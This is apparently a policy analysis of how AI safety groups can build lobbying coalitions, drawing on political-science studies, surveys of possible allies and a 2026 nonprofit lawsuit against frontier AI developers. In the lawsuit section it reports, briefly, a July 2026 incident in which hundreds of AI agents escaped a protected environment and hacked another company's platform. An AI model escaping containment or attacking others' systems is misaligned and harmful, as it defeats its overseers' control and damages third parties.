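With the lawmaker who needs only 50%, close allies do better separately. They have a 51% chance of winning separately and a 45% chance together, and neither minds much if the other's version passes. As their positions move further apart, each minds losing to the other's version more, and a compromise starts to look better than the gamble. So in this case the groups that join are the ones that disagree and have a reason to hide evidence. A moderate proposal from unlikely allies may be a sign that they have stopped checking each other's claims in public, even if it looks like the product of careful agreement.

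Dodyk's slides, *An Informational Theory of Lobbying Coalitions*, appear to present a later version of the model, in which the groups choose how thoroughly to investigate. The result is more pessimistic, because a coalition produces just enough evidence to persuade the lawmaker, even when the alternative is strong. The groups reliably produce more evidence only when they compete.

The slides give two real examples, and neither clearly shows that variety helps a coalition succeed. In 2009 the U.S. Climate Action Partnership, which included BP, the aluminium company Alcoa and the Environmental Defense Fund, published a compromise plan for a market in emission permits, with weak targets and many free permits. A bill modelled on it passed the House but failed in the Senate. The Coalition for Safe Affordable Food was a narrower alliance of biotechnology, grocery and pesticide companies. It campaigned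 against a "patchwork" of state rules on labelling genetically modified food, much as AI companies now complain about state AI laws. The coalition's first choice, a 2015 bill to block mandatory labels, never became law, but in 2016 Congress passed a lax national standard that the coalition supported.

Dodyk's model makes some strong assumptions. One is that groups don't care whether a policy works, though Dodyk expects similar results if they do. A more serious problem is the assumption that learning about one version of a policy reveals nothing about another that differs only slightly. In reality, a lawmaker who read a study of safety tests for large AI models would learn something about almost any bill that required them. Dodyk concedes that changing this assumption would alter the analysis but believes the main message would still hold.

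Choi (2026), in *Why Interest Groups With Divergent Goals Collaborate*, found evidence against this in comments on American climate regulation from 2010 to 2020. Comments that companies and environmental groups wrote together contained more information useful for carrying out the policy than those they wrote separately. This favours mixed coalitions, but Choi didn't measure what the groups left out, which is Dodyk's worry. Choi and Dodyk could both be right if joint comments contain more technical detail but fewer embarrassing facts.

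### Variety helps most when many lobbyists are involved

*Power to the Partners* (Dwidar 2025) lists four early studies, from 1993 to 2006, that found either no link or a negative link between lobbying in a coalition and getting results. Hanegraaff and Pritoni's point about weak groups may explain these findings. Later researchers have had more success by asking which coalitions win.

In *When Diversity Works*, Junk (2019) compared 122 coalitions on 50 political issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Some united different kinds of interest, such as business associations and charities, while others were more uniform. The diverse coalitions were more likely than the uniform ones to get what they wanted on issues that attracted a lot of lobbying, but less likely on issues that attracted little.

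Salience in this study means attention from lobbyists, which can differ from public attention. Junk gives two reasons why salience should matter. When many organisations are fighting over an issue, politicians worry more about the consequences of making a decision without broad support, so evidence of that support is more useful to them. Outside pressure also gives members of a mixed coalition a reason to stop quarrelling and do the coalition's work. On an issue that attracts few lobbyists, members still have the difficulty of agreeing with each other but gain little from it.

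### Evidence from Congress

In the United States, most bills die in committee because the chair never schedules them for consideration. Geoff Lorenz, a political scientist at the University of Nebraska-Lincoln, studied over 4,700 bills from 2005 to 2014 and summarises the results in LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress*. Committees were more likely to take up a bill if its supporters came from many different industries and causes. Campaign contributions from the interests on each side made almost no difference. Other things being equal, large coalitions did worse than small ones.

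Lorenz's explanation is that committee time is scarce and chairs don't want to waste it on bills that will fail later. Varied support suggests that a bill can get through the remaining stages, partly because different organisations have access to different legislators. This should matter more when the two parties share power, because a bill then has to satisfy more people. Consistent with this, diverse coalitions had more influence under divided government, while large uniform coalitions and those that gave a lot of money did not.

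Two Republican priorities from 2017 illustrate the pattern. The bill to repeal Barack Obama's health care law failed, and the organisations against it were much more varied than those in favour. The tax cut passed even though more organisations opposed it than supported it, which Lorenz attributes to the greater variety among its supporters. The comparison is weak evidence, since cutting taxes is easier than taking away people's health insurance.

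The larger sample has a problem too. The data came from MapLight, a nonprofit that recorded interest groups' public positions on bills and favoured prominent bills. If variety helps mainly on salient issues, as Junk found in Europe, such a sample may exaggerate how much variety helps on ordinary bills.

### Evidence from federal agencies

Congress often leaves the details of a law to a federal agency. The agency publishes a draft rule, invites comments, and has to respond to them when it issues the final rule. Organisations can sign a comment together, which gives researchers a written record of who was in the coalition and what it asked for.

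*Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (Dwidar 2021) uses these comments to study nearly 350 rules that agencies proposed between 2005 and 2015. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy* (2019), Dwidar explained how she measured influence. She removed headings, footnotes and common words, then used plagiarism-detection software to find phrases that a comment shared with the final rule. Shared phrases could also come from both texts quoting the draft rule, so she removed such quotations by hand from one year's comments (about 225). The new scores closely matched the old ones, with a correlation of 0.92.

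Comments from organisationally diverse coalitions, such as a company with a civil liberties group, shared more language with the final rules, but bipartisan coalitions had no such advantage. Dodyk credits her with finding that partisan diversity also helps, but that contradicts both the summary of the published study and her own account in the interview. In 2019 she reported no advantage for coalitions with greater resources, but in the published version, which should count for more, she found that richer and larger coalitions had more influence.

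A senator might care about bipartisan support even if an agency doesn't. Agency officials don't need 60 votes to write a rule, and they may care more about whether a comment is technically sound and whether its signers are likely to sue. Nelson and Yackee's 2012 study of rulemaking fits this explanation. In Dodyk's summary, they found that coalitions were influential when their members all backed one position and some could supply technical information.

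Dwidar also found that coalitions had more influence on less salient rules. This can be true even if, as Junk found, variety helps most on salient issues, because any coalition can change a rule more easily when fewer people are fighting over it. The two studies are harder to reconcile on the effect of variety, which helped Dwidar's coalitions overall, across rules that got very different amounts of attention, but did harm on less salient issues in Junk's study. The difference could come from the countries studied or from how each study measured success.

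Lobbying in coalitions doesn't help all groups equally. Dwidar's dissertation, *Power to the partner*, used comments from more than 12,000 organisations and found that coalition lobbying significantly increased the influence of mainstream groups but not of groups representing minorities, which did better when they had more elite partners. Her 2021 article, *Coalitional Lobbying and Intersectional Representation in American Rulemaking*, found that coalition work alone didn't predict influence on behalf of the most disadvantaged people, but organisational variety and money did. Her later book covers more than 1,700 coalitions and adds that the successful ones were organised so that their members could learn from each other and adapt.

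Many AI safety groups are already well connected, unlike groups that represent minorities, but both kinds of group have few members. If the same pattern holds, a small AI safety group would gain less from ten allies like itself than from one with money or standing.

### Who does the work

In most coalitions, a few members write the drafts and visit lawmakers' offices while the rest lend their names, so a coalition with an impressive list of members can do very little. Heaney and Leifeld asked why groups work harder for some coalitions than for others. They interviewed congressional staff and representatives of interest groups and coalitions in American health policy, starting from a list of the most prominent groups in 2003. Because many groups belonged to several coalitions, they could compare how much the same group contributed to each.

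Members contributed more to coalitions that had ties to both parties. Heaney and Leifeld had thought the opposite might happen, because a group could fear offending its own party's leaders. They suggest that members see bipartisanship as a sign that the coalition will probably win, which makes it worth the effort. There was also some evidence that groups worked harder alongside groups they already had connections with, but this depended on how the researchers set up the statistical model.

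This helps explain how bipartisan coalitions could do well in Congress even if lawmakers ignored the mix of parties, because the coalitions' members might work harder. But the study measured only effort, which doesn't guarantee success.

Most coalitions are also small. Newmark and Nownes (2025), in *Interest Group Coalitions in the States*, surveyed over 2,000 lobbyists in all 50 American states. Nearly all the groups joined coalitions, but these usually had ten members or fewer. The best predictor of how many coalitions a group joined was whether it faced powerful opponents. Groups that joined more coalitions considered themselves more powerful, but lobbyists may overrate their own influence, and groups that are already powerful probably get more invitations.

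### What the correlations can't show

All these statistical studies have the same weakness, which is that nobody assigns allies to bills at random. A bill that is well written, popular and cheap will attract a wide range of supporters and will also tend to pass, even if no lawmaker looks at the list of supporters. Groups may also join late, once a bill looks likely to pass, to share the credit. Other groups recruit widely because they are losing, which can make broad coalitions look less effective than they are. Researchers can allow for some of this by comparing similar bills, but they can't measure everything that makes a bill likely to pass.

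Shared language is also ambiguous evidence of influence. An agency might have planned a change before reading the comment that proposed it, or several commenters might have copied the wording from the same law firm. The importance of the shared phrases is also hard to judge. As Dwidar says, five words can decide who a rule protects, but a phrase that short may also just make a definition neater.

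A few experiments avoid the problem that bills that attract allies may differ from those that don't. LaPira (2011), in *Lobbying Influence and Agenda Setting in Congress*, found that participants in a decision experiment gave priority to issues backed by credible coalitions. This supports the idea that people use coalitions as a clue, although ranking issues in an experiment is much easier than casting a vote that donors and party leaders will remember. Junk and Aizenberg, in *Teaming up with strangers?*, ran a survey experiment on how groups choose their partners, partly because earlier work was only correlational. Neither experiment can show whether adding a church to a union's campaign would get a bill passed.

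The studies are hard to combine because they measure different things. Junk measured whether coalitions got their preferred policy, Lorenz whether a committee considered a bill, and Dwidar how much wording an agency adopted. *Lobbying coalitions and their determinants*, a systematic review, notes that medical researchers can pool their results statistically because their methods are comparable, which is much harder in social science. So there is no single figure for how much an unlikely ally improves the odds. Several imperfect studies mostly agree that variety helps, which is better evidence than any one of them provides, but they could share the same bias.

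### AI bills in a crowded lobby

None of these studies is about AI. Junk's is probably the most relevant, because the big American fights over AI law now attract heavy lobbying. Meta, venture capitalists, AI companies, unions and child-safety groups all lobby on preemption, and a similar range of groups lobbies on binding rules for the leading developers. In such fights, a coalition of only AI safety groups should do worse than one that also includes organisations with different interests. Lorenz's results support this for the committee stage, which most AI bills never get past.

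Public attention is a less reliable guide. AI can be in the news every day while almost nobody lobbies over the form that companies use to report accidents, or over how a standards body defines a dangerous capability. On questions like these, Junk's results favour a small group of specialists who agree, though Dwidar's suggest that a varied group could still do well with a federal agency. A bill that a few experts drafted without much interference may also attract a well-funded opponent later. That would be the time to bring in unlikely allies, and state lobbyists seem to look for them then. But allies who had no part in the drafting may want to reopen the bill.

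These studies help least with deciding whom to invite. They mostly count the kinds of organisation in a coalition, so a group made up of a teachers' union, a church and a software company counts as equally varied whichever committee it lobbies. But a committee chair from a rural district who has never listened to any of the three might be more impressed by one letter from the state's farmers.

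## Which groups to recruit, and by what criteria

One letter from the farmers could matter so much because the bill can't move without the committee chair, who is undecided. A pivotal ally is one that can persuade decision-makers whose support a bill needs and doesn't yet have. Most organisations, even large ones, are pivotal for very few bills. A pivotal group may still be a poor choice if it won't accept the text of the bill, or if other members would leave the coalition when it joins.

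### Six criteria

An AI safety group can ask six questions about a possible ally:

1. Does it agree with the text of the policy? A group that likes the slogan may object once it reads the clause on testing.
2. Is it pivotal?
3. Is it credible because it is independent? Lawmakers have less reason to doubt a group that takes no money from AI companies or from AI safety donors.
4. Does it have members, staff and money that will last? Many bills fail in their first session, and companies can challenge a law in court after it passes.
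5. Who will leave, or refuse to join, because of it?
6. Does it behave reliably? Allies need to keep confidences, stick to the agreed request, and give warning before they make a deal of their own.

The first question is close to a requirement, because a group that rejects the main clause is an opponent. On the other five, a coalition usually has to accept weaker answers to some in exchange for stronger answers to others.

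Suppose a bill has 56 votes in the Senate and needs 60. A big union supports it, but every senator who listens to the union is already among the 56, so the union adds no votes. A populist conservative group could bring in five Republicans, but three of the 56 would then drop out, leaving 58. A small veterans' association could bring in four senators without losing any. It is the smallest and poorest of the three groups, but the only one that gets the bill to 60. Campaigners never have figures this neat, but they can list the undecided senators and ask each senator's staff whom the senator listens to.

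### Where the criteria conflict

The groups that agree most with a bill are usually close to lawmakers who already support it. A pivotal ally often comes from the other side, so it is more likely to want changes and upset existing members. In The Daily Signal's *Inside 'the Most Brutal Fight in Washington'*, a Trump administration official blamed the whole controversy over AI on the campaigners' methods and backgrounds. That explanation ignores the companies' financial interest in avoiding regulation, but many people in politics do judge a bill by who supports it. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* covered bills in Nebraska, Utah and Tennessee, and some critics urged conservatives to be wary. A progressive ally that helps a bill in California could get the same bill defeated in Utah.

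A group's independence often conflicts with its ability to last. A group of volunteers whose children were harmed is hard to accuse of working for someone else, but it may not last two years without paid staff. If an AI safety donor pays for the staff, opponents can call the group a front.

Elections also change which allies are most useful. In 2025 Republicans held the presidency and both houses of Congress, so an ally with access only to Democrats could help block a federal bill but not pass one. Democrats won back Congress in November 2026, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). From January 2027 they choose the committee chairs, which makes unions and civil-rights groups more useful. But Democrats still lack the 60 senators needed to end a filibuster, and overriding a Trump veto takes two-thirds of both houses. AI safety groups will therefore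 need some Republican support to pass a bill, whichever party runs the committees.

| Group | Whom it might move | What it would probably refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Trade unions | Democratic committee chairs, a few populist Republicans | Weaker bargaining rights; for building unions, a halt to data centres |
| Parents' and child-safety groups | State legislators in both parties | Limits on families' right to sue |
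| Religious bodies | Legislators with many churchgoing voters | Legal personhood for AI systems |
| Populist conservatives | Republican senators, the White House | International bodies with power over the United States |
| Opponents of data centres | County boards, state legislators | Any deal that lets their local project go ahead |
| Performers, writers and artists | Legislators from California and New York | Free use of their work in training |
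| Civil-rights and AI ethics groups | Democratic legislators, state agencies | Bills that deal only with future catastrophes |
| Consumer groups | State legislators, courts | Legal immunity for companies |
| National-security specialists | Defence and intelligence committees | A pause that binds America but not China |
| State legislators and attorneys general | Themselves and their colleagues | A federal ban on state AI laws |

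### Unions, parents and churches

Unions want a say in how employers use AI and help for workers who lose their jobs to it. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes how union leaders opposed the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws, along with religious conservatives and populists from both parties. Randi Weingarten, who leads the American Federation of Teachers, told The Verge that the Pro-Human AI Declaration was the mission statement of a strategic alliance between political opponents. Members' dues pay for full-time staff, so a union can work on a bill for years without AI money. Some Republicans may also listen to the Teamsters, whose president spoke at the Republican convention in 2024.

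Agreeing on the text is harder. Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025), in *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*, try to combine AI safety with protecting workers. They cite a 21% fall in job posts for writing and coding after ChatGPT appeared, and recommend support for displaced workers and royalties for people whose work trains AI. They also suggest that replacing human labour with AI could contribute to loss of control, because people may then have less influence over society. A union could accept all of this without asking for safety tests, so it helps to find out early whether the union would keep fighting for the tests if it got money for retraining first.

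Parents' and child-safety groups want limits on chatbots that befriend children, and they can reach Republicans who might never meet an AI safety group. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, told Transformer that her first thought about the moratorium was that it would undo a child-protection law her legislature had just passed. The legislature would not meet again for two years. In March 2026, conservative organisations and child-safety advocates launched the Alliance for a Better Future, which wants tougher laws on AI and children's online safety (Axios, *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules*, 2026).

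That same month, child-safety advocates and other nonprofits, including the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026), signed a letter asking OpenAI to withdraw a California ballot initiative called the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. They objected that the protections were too narrow, that the measure would limit families' ability to sue, and that a company was writing its own rules. So these groups won't accept a child-safety measure if they think it's a bad one.

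Churches have members, buildings and moral authority that don't depend on anyone's view of AI. The Congress of Christian Leaders and the G20 Interfaith Forum Association both back *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, and Pope Leo XIV said in 2025 that AI posed new challenges for human dignity, justice and labour. These concerns give churches reason to care about human control of AI even if they doubt that it will kill anyone. A bishop's statement doesn't commit parishioners' votes, though, and American churches are charities, which can lobby only a little. Some churches would also hesitate to join partners who campaign for abortion rights, although opponents and defenders of abortion fought the "family cap" on welfare together in the 1990s.

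### Populist conservatives, data-centre opponents and artists

In May 2026 more than 60 allies of Trump urged him in a letter to require testing and government approval of potentially dangerous frontier systems before deployment. The letter, quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), also attacks AI executives as "unelected elites". Its request is closer to what AI safety groups want than most demands from unions or parents. Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* (2026) lists Steve Bannon among the signatories. It also reports that several companies had already agreed to give the government early access to new models, whereas the signatories wanted such checks to be compulsory.

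Populist conservatives can get the president's attention, which few other allies can, but it's unclear how far they can change his mind. They didn't get what they wanted in September, when OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House accord that asks companies to commission outside safety checks. The accord has no binding timeline or penalties (EconoTimes, *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems*, 2026).

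People who fight a local data centre come from both parties and attend meetings, and they may need to win only one more vote on a county board to block a permit. But their interest may not extend beyond their own county. In August 2025, Tucson's city council unanimously refused to annex land for a data centre called Project Blue, which residents opposed partly because of its water use. The developer kept the site, just outside the city, and switched to a cooling system that uses much less water. These groups are most useful for bills about data centres and can't be expected to lobby for model testing.

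Performers, writers and artists want companies to get permission and pay before training AI on their work. Some of them are famous, and their complaint is easy to understand. In December 2025 the journalist John Carreyrou and other writers sued six AI companies, alleging that they had trained models on pirated books, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI Hit With Copyright Suit from Writers* (2025). Carreyrou had opted out of a $1.5 billion settlement between Anthropic and a larger class of authors. So some will refuse a payout, but a licensing deal could satisfy many artists without making the models any safer. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA is probably a better long-term partner than a group formed around one lawsuit, because it has to negotiate over AI in every new contract.

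### Advocacy groups, security specialists and state officials

Civil-rights and AI ethics groups want companies to test for discrimination, disclose how their systems work and take responsibility for the harm they cause. Fortune (2025) reported in July that supporters of rapid development had almost entirely displaced the ethics and safety people who had worked on AI policy under Joe Biden. The ethics and safety camps had a reason to put their quarrel aside because both had lost access.

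They have since cooperated on at least one narrow court brief, which defended a Californian law that makes developers disclose information about their training data. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit, organised the brief after xAI challenged the law. The signatories included EPIC, the AI safety group Encode AI, the children's group Fairplay and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, which campaigns against pornography. They didn't need to agree on why the public should know what is in the data. Civil-rights groups would be much harder to bring into a coalition with people they regard as hostile to minorities.

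Consumer groups have lawyers and long experience of fighting companies. In 2025 Public Citizen, which Ralph Nader founded in 1971, demanded that OpenAI withdraw its video tool Sora 2 and urged the federal government to stop using xAI's chatbot, Grok. It also wrote a model state law on the use of AI in health-insurance decisions. It could help an AI safety group draft bills and go to court. Republicans may be wary of it, since it also campaigns for government health insurance for everyone and against much of what Trump does. It would almost certainly oppose giving companies immunity from lawsuits in exchange for safety rules.

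National-security specialists include former officials and researchers on biological weapons and cyberattacks. They want to keep dangerous capabilities away from terrorists and rival states. In 2025 China hawks got a rule into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill that would have put American buyers of advanced AI chips ahead of Chinese ones, but negotiators left it out of the final law. National-security specialists are credible with Republicans who dismiss activists, because few people suspect a retired general of wanting to hold back American technology. The group is small, and most of its members would reject a pause that China didn't join. They may also want to keep test results secret, which consumer and ethics groups would oppose.

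State legislators and attorneys general are allies who can also make policy decisions. A legislator, for example, can introduce a bill that an advocacy group can only propose. Alex Bores, a Democratic member of New York's assembly, sponsored the RAISE Act, which sets safety requirements for leading developers. Semafor's *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* reports that his campaign for Congress got a boost when the industry super PAC Leading the Future made him its first target.

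An attorney general can sue without waiting for a legislature. In 2026 Florida's attorney general, a Republican, sued OpenAI under the state's consumer-protection law, alleging that ChatGPT has aided mass shooters, encouraged suicides and addicted children. The state wants a court to stop OpenAI from collecting children's data without parental consent and from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe. The privacy group EPIC welcomes the suit in *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, which shows that it will publicly support a Republican official when it agrees with the legal case. But even if Florida wins everything it asks for, OpenAI won't have to test whether a model can help make a bioweapon.

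### National conservatives or fairness advocates?

In September 2025, users of LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, argued about whether national conservatives or the AI Ethics faction's bias-and-fairness advocates made better allies. National conservatives combine nationalism with traditional religion and distrust of global elites. The thread, *MAGA speakers at NatCon were mostly against AI*, began with excerpts from a news report on the National Conservatism Conference (NatCon) in Washington.

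Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor at the University of New Mexico, had spoken there and defended the alliance. He describes himself as a conservative and has followed AI for 35 years. His talk, published as *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (2025), began with the risk of human extinction. He spent most of it on what superintelligence would do to education, work, marriage and religion even if humanity survived, because he finds that many people seem unconcerned about extinction.

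Miller's case for the alliance is mainly about power. Republicans controlled the government, and Trump listened to advisers who wanted faster AI development. National conservatives also had influence in Washington. About 1,200 people had registered for the conference, including many administration staff, and the speakers included several senior officials and three senators. Miller argued that most AI safety advocates lean left and had ignored these potential allies.

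A commenter called dr_s doubted that the conservatives at NatCon would be reliable allies. Many of their complaints seemed to be that AI had the wrong politics, which a company could fix by training a model to sound conservative. The commenter also called Trump a "single point of failure", because much of the movement would follow him if he decided that AI was good. The commenter would happily have worked with the Catholic Church, whose views seemed more consistent.

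Another participant objected that national conservatives would be useful only as tie-breakers. Most of what angered people at the conference, such as sexualised chatbots or AI companies' hostility to religion, had little to do with AI safety. On the few relevant points, such as opposing an arms race and breaking up Silicon Valley's power, many Democrats and fairness advocates already agreed. National conservatives were therefore worth recruiting for a single campaign, like the one against the moratorium, but a lasting relationship with them would bring little. Fairness advocates shared more of the agenda, including support for technical safety research.

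A group that agrees with a coalition isn't necessarily useful to it. A pivotal ally can bring in votes the coalition lacks. In 2025 the Senate had 53 Republicans, so a bill that every Democrat supported still needed 13 of them to reach 60 votes. Another fairness group was unlikely to win over any of them. National conservatives might have won over some, but the three senators who spoke at NatCon, Jim Banks, Josh Hawley and Eric Schmitt, would still have left the bill ten votes short.

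The objection is stronger against an international agreement. Miller told the conference that America and China were racing off the same cliff and would both stop once they understood this. But nationalists who distrust the United Nations may not want a treaty that lets foreign inspectors into American data centres. The conservatives would probably be harder to persuade, and their support would be even more necessary because ratifying a treaty takes two-thirds of the Senate, or 67 votes if everyone is present.

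Events since then fit Miller's view better than his critics'. After Trump signed his order against state AI laws in December 2025, Hawley and Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, objected, according to The Daily Signal. The letter of May 2026 asked for a specific safety policy that went beyond anything Trump had ordered. So some populists will push the president on AI. But the letter also praised his leadership, and asking him to do more is easier than voting against him.

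The alliance could also drive away AI safety groups' existing supporters. In the talk, Miller proposed treating developers of superintelligence as traitors and "apostates to our faith". He also described rationalists, the community around LessWrong, as believers in a techno-utopian cult. Kaj Sotala, another member of the forum, replied that listeners who found this convincing would stop trusting many of the people who understood AI safety best. Miller answered that moral stigma was the main weapon available, and that technical safety work often just helped companies look responsible. If he's right about that work, losing the researchers matters less. But lawmakers listen to AI safety groups largely because of the groups' technical expertise, so the groups would be giving up their best asset for an ally that may not need them.

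Civil-rights groups have a different reason to stay away. The Argument's *A tale of two ballrooms* describes NatCon as a showcase for a movement that wants to return to ethnic nationalism, with speeches against mass immigration and "wokeness". Some forum members thought any alliance would make them complicit in the administration's conduct. Others argued that allies needn't be friends, citing America's alliance with the Soviet Union against Hitler.

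For a federal law on testing, national conservatives look more valuable, because Democrats are likely to support such a law anyway and Republicans aren't. For a state law in California or New York, where Democrats dominate, fairness advocates can help more and conservatives may do harm. An AI safety group that works at both levels could ask each camp separately to support the same clauses. The Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit founded in Washington in 2025, has run advertisements with different messages for different political audiences, according to Wikipedia's *Alliance for Secure AI*. Separate appeals work only if their messages are consistent, since each camp can read what the other was told.

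Both camps might accept trade unions as an ally. At NatCon, Michael Toscano, who runs a family-policy initiative on technology, suggested working with unions because of their long experience of technological change. Unions already work with civil-rights groups, so they could carry a proposal between people who won't meet.

### How unlikely partnerships form

In *Power in a Union*, Heersink and Lacombe (2023) studied two partnerships between unions and gay-rights activists, at a time when many on each side thought they had nothing in common. They conclude that such partnerships become possible when both groups face the same opponent and neither can beat it alone. Leaders then have to persuade their members that the two groups belong on the same side, and set up ways for them to work together.

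In 1973 Teamsters who drove beer lorries in the San Francisco area went on strike against the brewer Coors and its distributors. When the strike failed they called a boycott, which got little support outside the labour movement. Allan Baird, who ran it, asked the gay activist Harvey Milk for help, and Milk asked for union jobs for openly gay drivers in return. They had an easy argument against Coors, because it used a lie-detector test to ask job applicants whether they were homosexual and whether they were pro-union. Gay activists took leaflets round the bars, and more than a hundred stopped selling Coors.

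The alliance also survived some attempts to break it. The Teamsters formally withdrew in 1975 because their regional leaders disagreed, but activists kept the boycott going. In 1978 Coors added "sexual preference" to its non-discrimination policy. Howard Wallace, a gay activist and union member, replied that the promise would be worthless without a union to enforce it. AI companies can make similar offers to one part of a coalition. Organisers could respond as Wallace did, by showing the favoured group why it still needs the others.

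The second case is from the British miners' strike of 1984 and 1985, when a London group called Lesbians and Gays Support the Miners gave £20,000 to a mining community in south Wales. Activists stayed with miners' families, many of whom had never knowingly met a gay person. The strike failed, but later in 1985 the miners' union backed a resolution committing the Labour Party to gay rights, and it passed. The activists had helped first and hoped for something later, and an AI safety group might likewise help a union with its own fight over workplace surveillance before asking for support on frontier AI.

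AI safety groups and their possible allies meet the first two conditions fairly often. Rich technology companies oppose all of them, and few of these groups could win alone. Coors's lie-detector test has a rough counterpart in contracts that stop employees from criticising an AI company. Such contracts can silence both a worker with a grievance and an engineer with a safety warning. People who belong to both communities are rarer. Miller is one, but he told one of his communities that the other was part of the problem, whereas Wallace played down the differences between his.

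Heersink and Lacombe chose two cases in which a partnership did form, so they can't tell how often the same conditions fail to produce one, and they are careful not to generalise. They were also interested in partnerships that outlast a single campaign. A coalition that wants to pass one bill may not need members who are close enough to visit each other's homes.

### Four nonprofits sue to stop frontier AI

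On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Irreplaceable Education Fund sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. All four groups joined in a claim about catastrophic risk, although they have different priorities. Public Citizen is a consumer group that had mostly worked on AI's present harms. Heat Initiative campaigns for children's safety online. The Alliance warns about advanced AI, and its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, is a Republican strategist.

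According to EconoTimes, the plaintiffs asked that the companies be barred from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best one on the day of the suit. They also asked that the companies be barred from letting AI systems carry out or direct research into more capable systems on their own.

In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that AI companies' warnings about the danger of AI are true. They begin with incidents from that year, including one in July in which hundreds of AI agents escaped from a protected environment at OpenAI and hacked another company's platform. They then quote the companies' own leaders, such as Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at about 25%, and write, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." The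 plaintiffs could have argued only that the executives' words and actions didn't match, which wouldn't have required them to take a position on extinction.

Using the executives' warnings makes the claim easier for a group like Heat Initiative to adopt, because the group doesn't need its own experts on superintelligence or have to persuade its supporters that a think tank's forecast is right. The July escape probably helped too, because it gave people who care about present harms an example of loss of control that had already happened.

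The law also led the plaintiffs to combine present and future harms. They are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property, so a prediction of human extinction would not have been enough to get them into court. In 2023 the state's supreme court accepted that an organisation can meet this test by diverting staff time to deal with a threat to its mission, and the plaintiffs say they had to take resources away from other work. They also allege that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's property, such as computer systems.

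The four plaintiffs had existing ties. Three of them also back the Pro-Human AI Declaration, as does LASST, whose lawyer Tyler Whitmer is one of the plaintiffs' counsel. Heat Initiative and the Alliance both signed LASST's brief on training data. The lead lawyer, Matthew Platkin, was New Jersey's attorney general until early 2026; Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) mentions part of this. Heersink and Lacombe would look for ties like these, though these ones connect a small circle of professional advocates. None of the plaintiffs is a union, church or large membership body of parents.

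Judged as a lobbying coalition, this one is strong on agreement, since all four members accepted the same detailed text, but its membership is weaker. That weakness matters less in court, because a judge has to decide whether the companies broke the law. A senator may be impressed that a progressive consumer group and a Republican strategist want the same thing, so the variety may still help if legislators in Sacramento or Washington take up the same demand.

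Joining a lawsuit takes more commitment than signing a declaration, because plaintiffs have to answer the companies' lawyers and may have to hand over documents. Their response to a settlement offer would show how firmly they hold the catastrophic-risk claim. If the offer included strict protections for children but no freeze, Heat Initiative could get much of what it has always wanted, while the Alliance for Secure AI would have little reason to accept.

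## AI companies as allies

Anthropic, one of the companies that the four nonprofits sued in November, is also the largest known donor to Public First Action, the best-funded group campaigning for AI rules. A company that asks for limits on its own product may fear what it is building, expect the limits to hurt its competitors more, or both. A well-known theory of regulation suggests that the competitive motive often helps a law pass.

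### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1976 the economist Bruce Yandle took a government job reviewing proposed regulations. He expected businesses to oppose costly rules, but some were afraid he would get rid of rules they liked. Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains this with the laws that closed American bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because their legal competitors had to shut for a day.

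The Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to vote for the law, and the bootleggers give them money. Yandle thinks passing such a law usually takes both. In a 1999 article, *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, he adds that the Baptists help the bootleggers by watching for bars that open illegally.

But Baptists and bootleggers don't want quite the same law. Baptists might ban all drinking on Sundays, while bootleggers want to stop only the legal sales. Whether a firm profits therefore depends on the details of the law. In 1977 Congress required every new coal-fired power station to install scrubbers, expensive equipment that removes sulphur from the smoke, even if the station burned low-sulphur coal. Most environmental groups celebrated. So did producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern states, because their western rivals had lost the advantage of a cleaner product. A simple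 limit on emissions would have let each power station find the cheapest way to meet it. Yandle regards rules that prescribe a technology, or are more lenient on existing plants than on new ones, as signs that a firm has influenced the wording.

An AI law could work the same way. Suppose it requires safety tests costing $10 million a year. A developer with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on the tests, while a rival with $50 million would spend 20%. The larger developer could sincerely believe in the tests and still gain an advantage over its rival from them.

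The bootleggers-and-Baptists theory is too easy to apply, because almost any rule helps some firm. Yandle himself jokes that bootleggers and Baptists are everywhere. Nor is a rule bad just because a firm profits from it, since closing bars may reduce drinking even if bootleggers gain. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a regulatory economist's review of the theory, found that the success of a moral argument also depends on who is in power. With Trump in the White House, staying ahead of China is probably a more effective argument than preventing extinction.

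### Anthropic and Public First Action

Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action on 12 February (Anthropic, 2026) and another $20 million on 21 July (Anthropic, 2026). According to the second announcement, the group can't use either gift to influence elections. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, separately gave $1 million of his own to a super PAC on the same side (Baeza Garcia, 2026), and that money can go to elections. The restriction on Anthropic's gifts may not change much. If Public First Action was going to spend other donors' money on public education anyway, it can now use Anthropic's for that and spend the other donors' money on campaigns.

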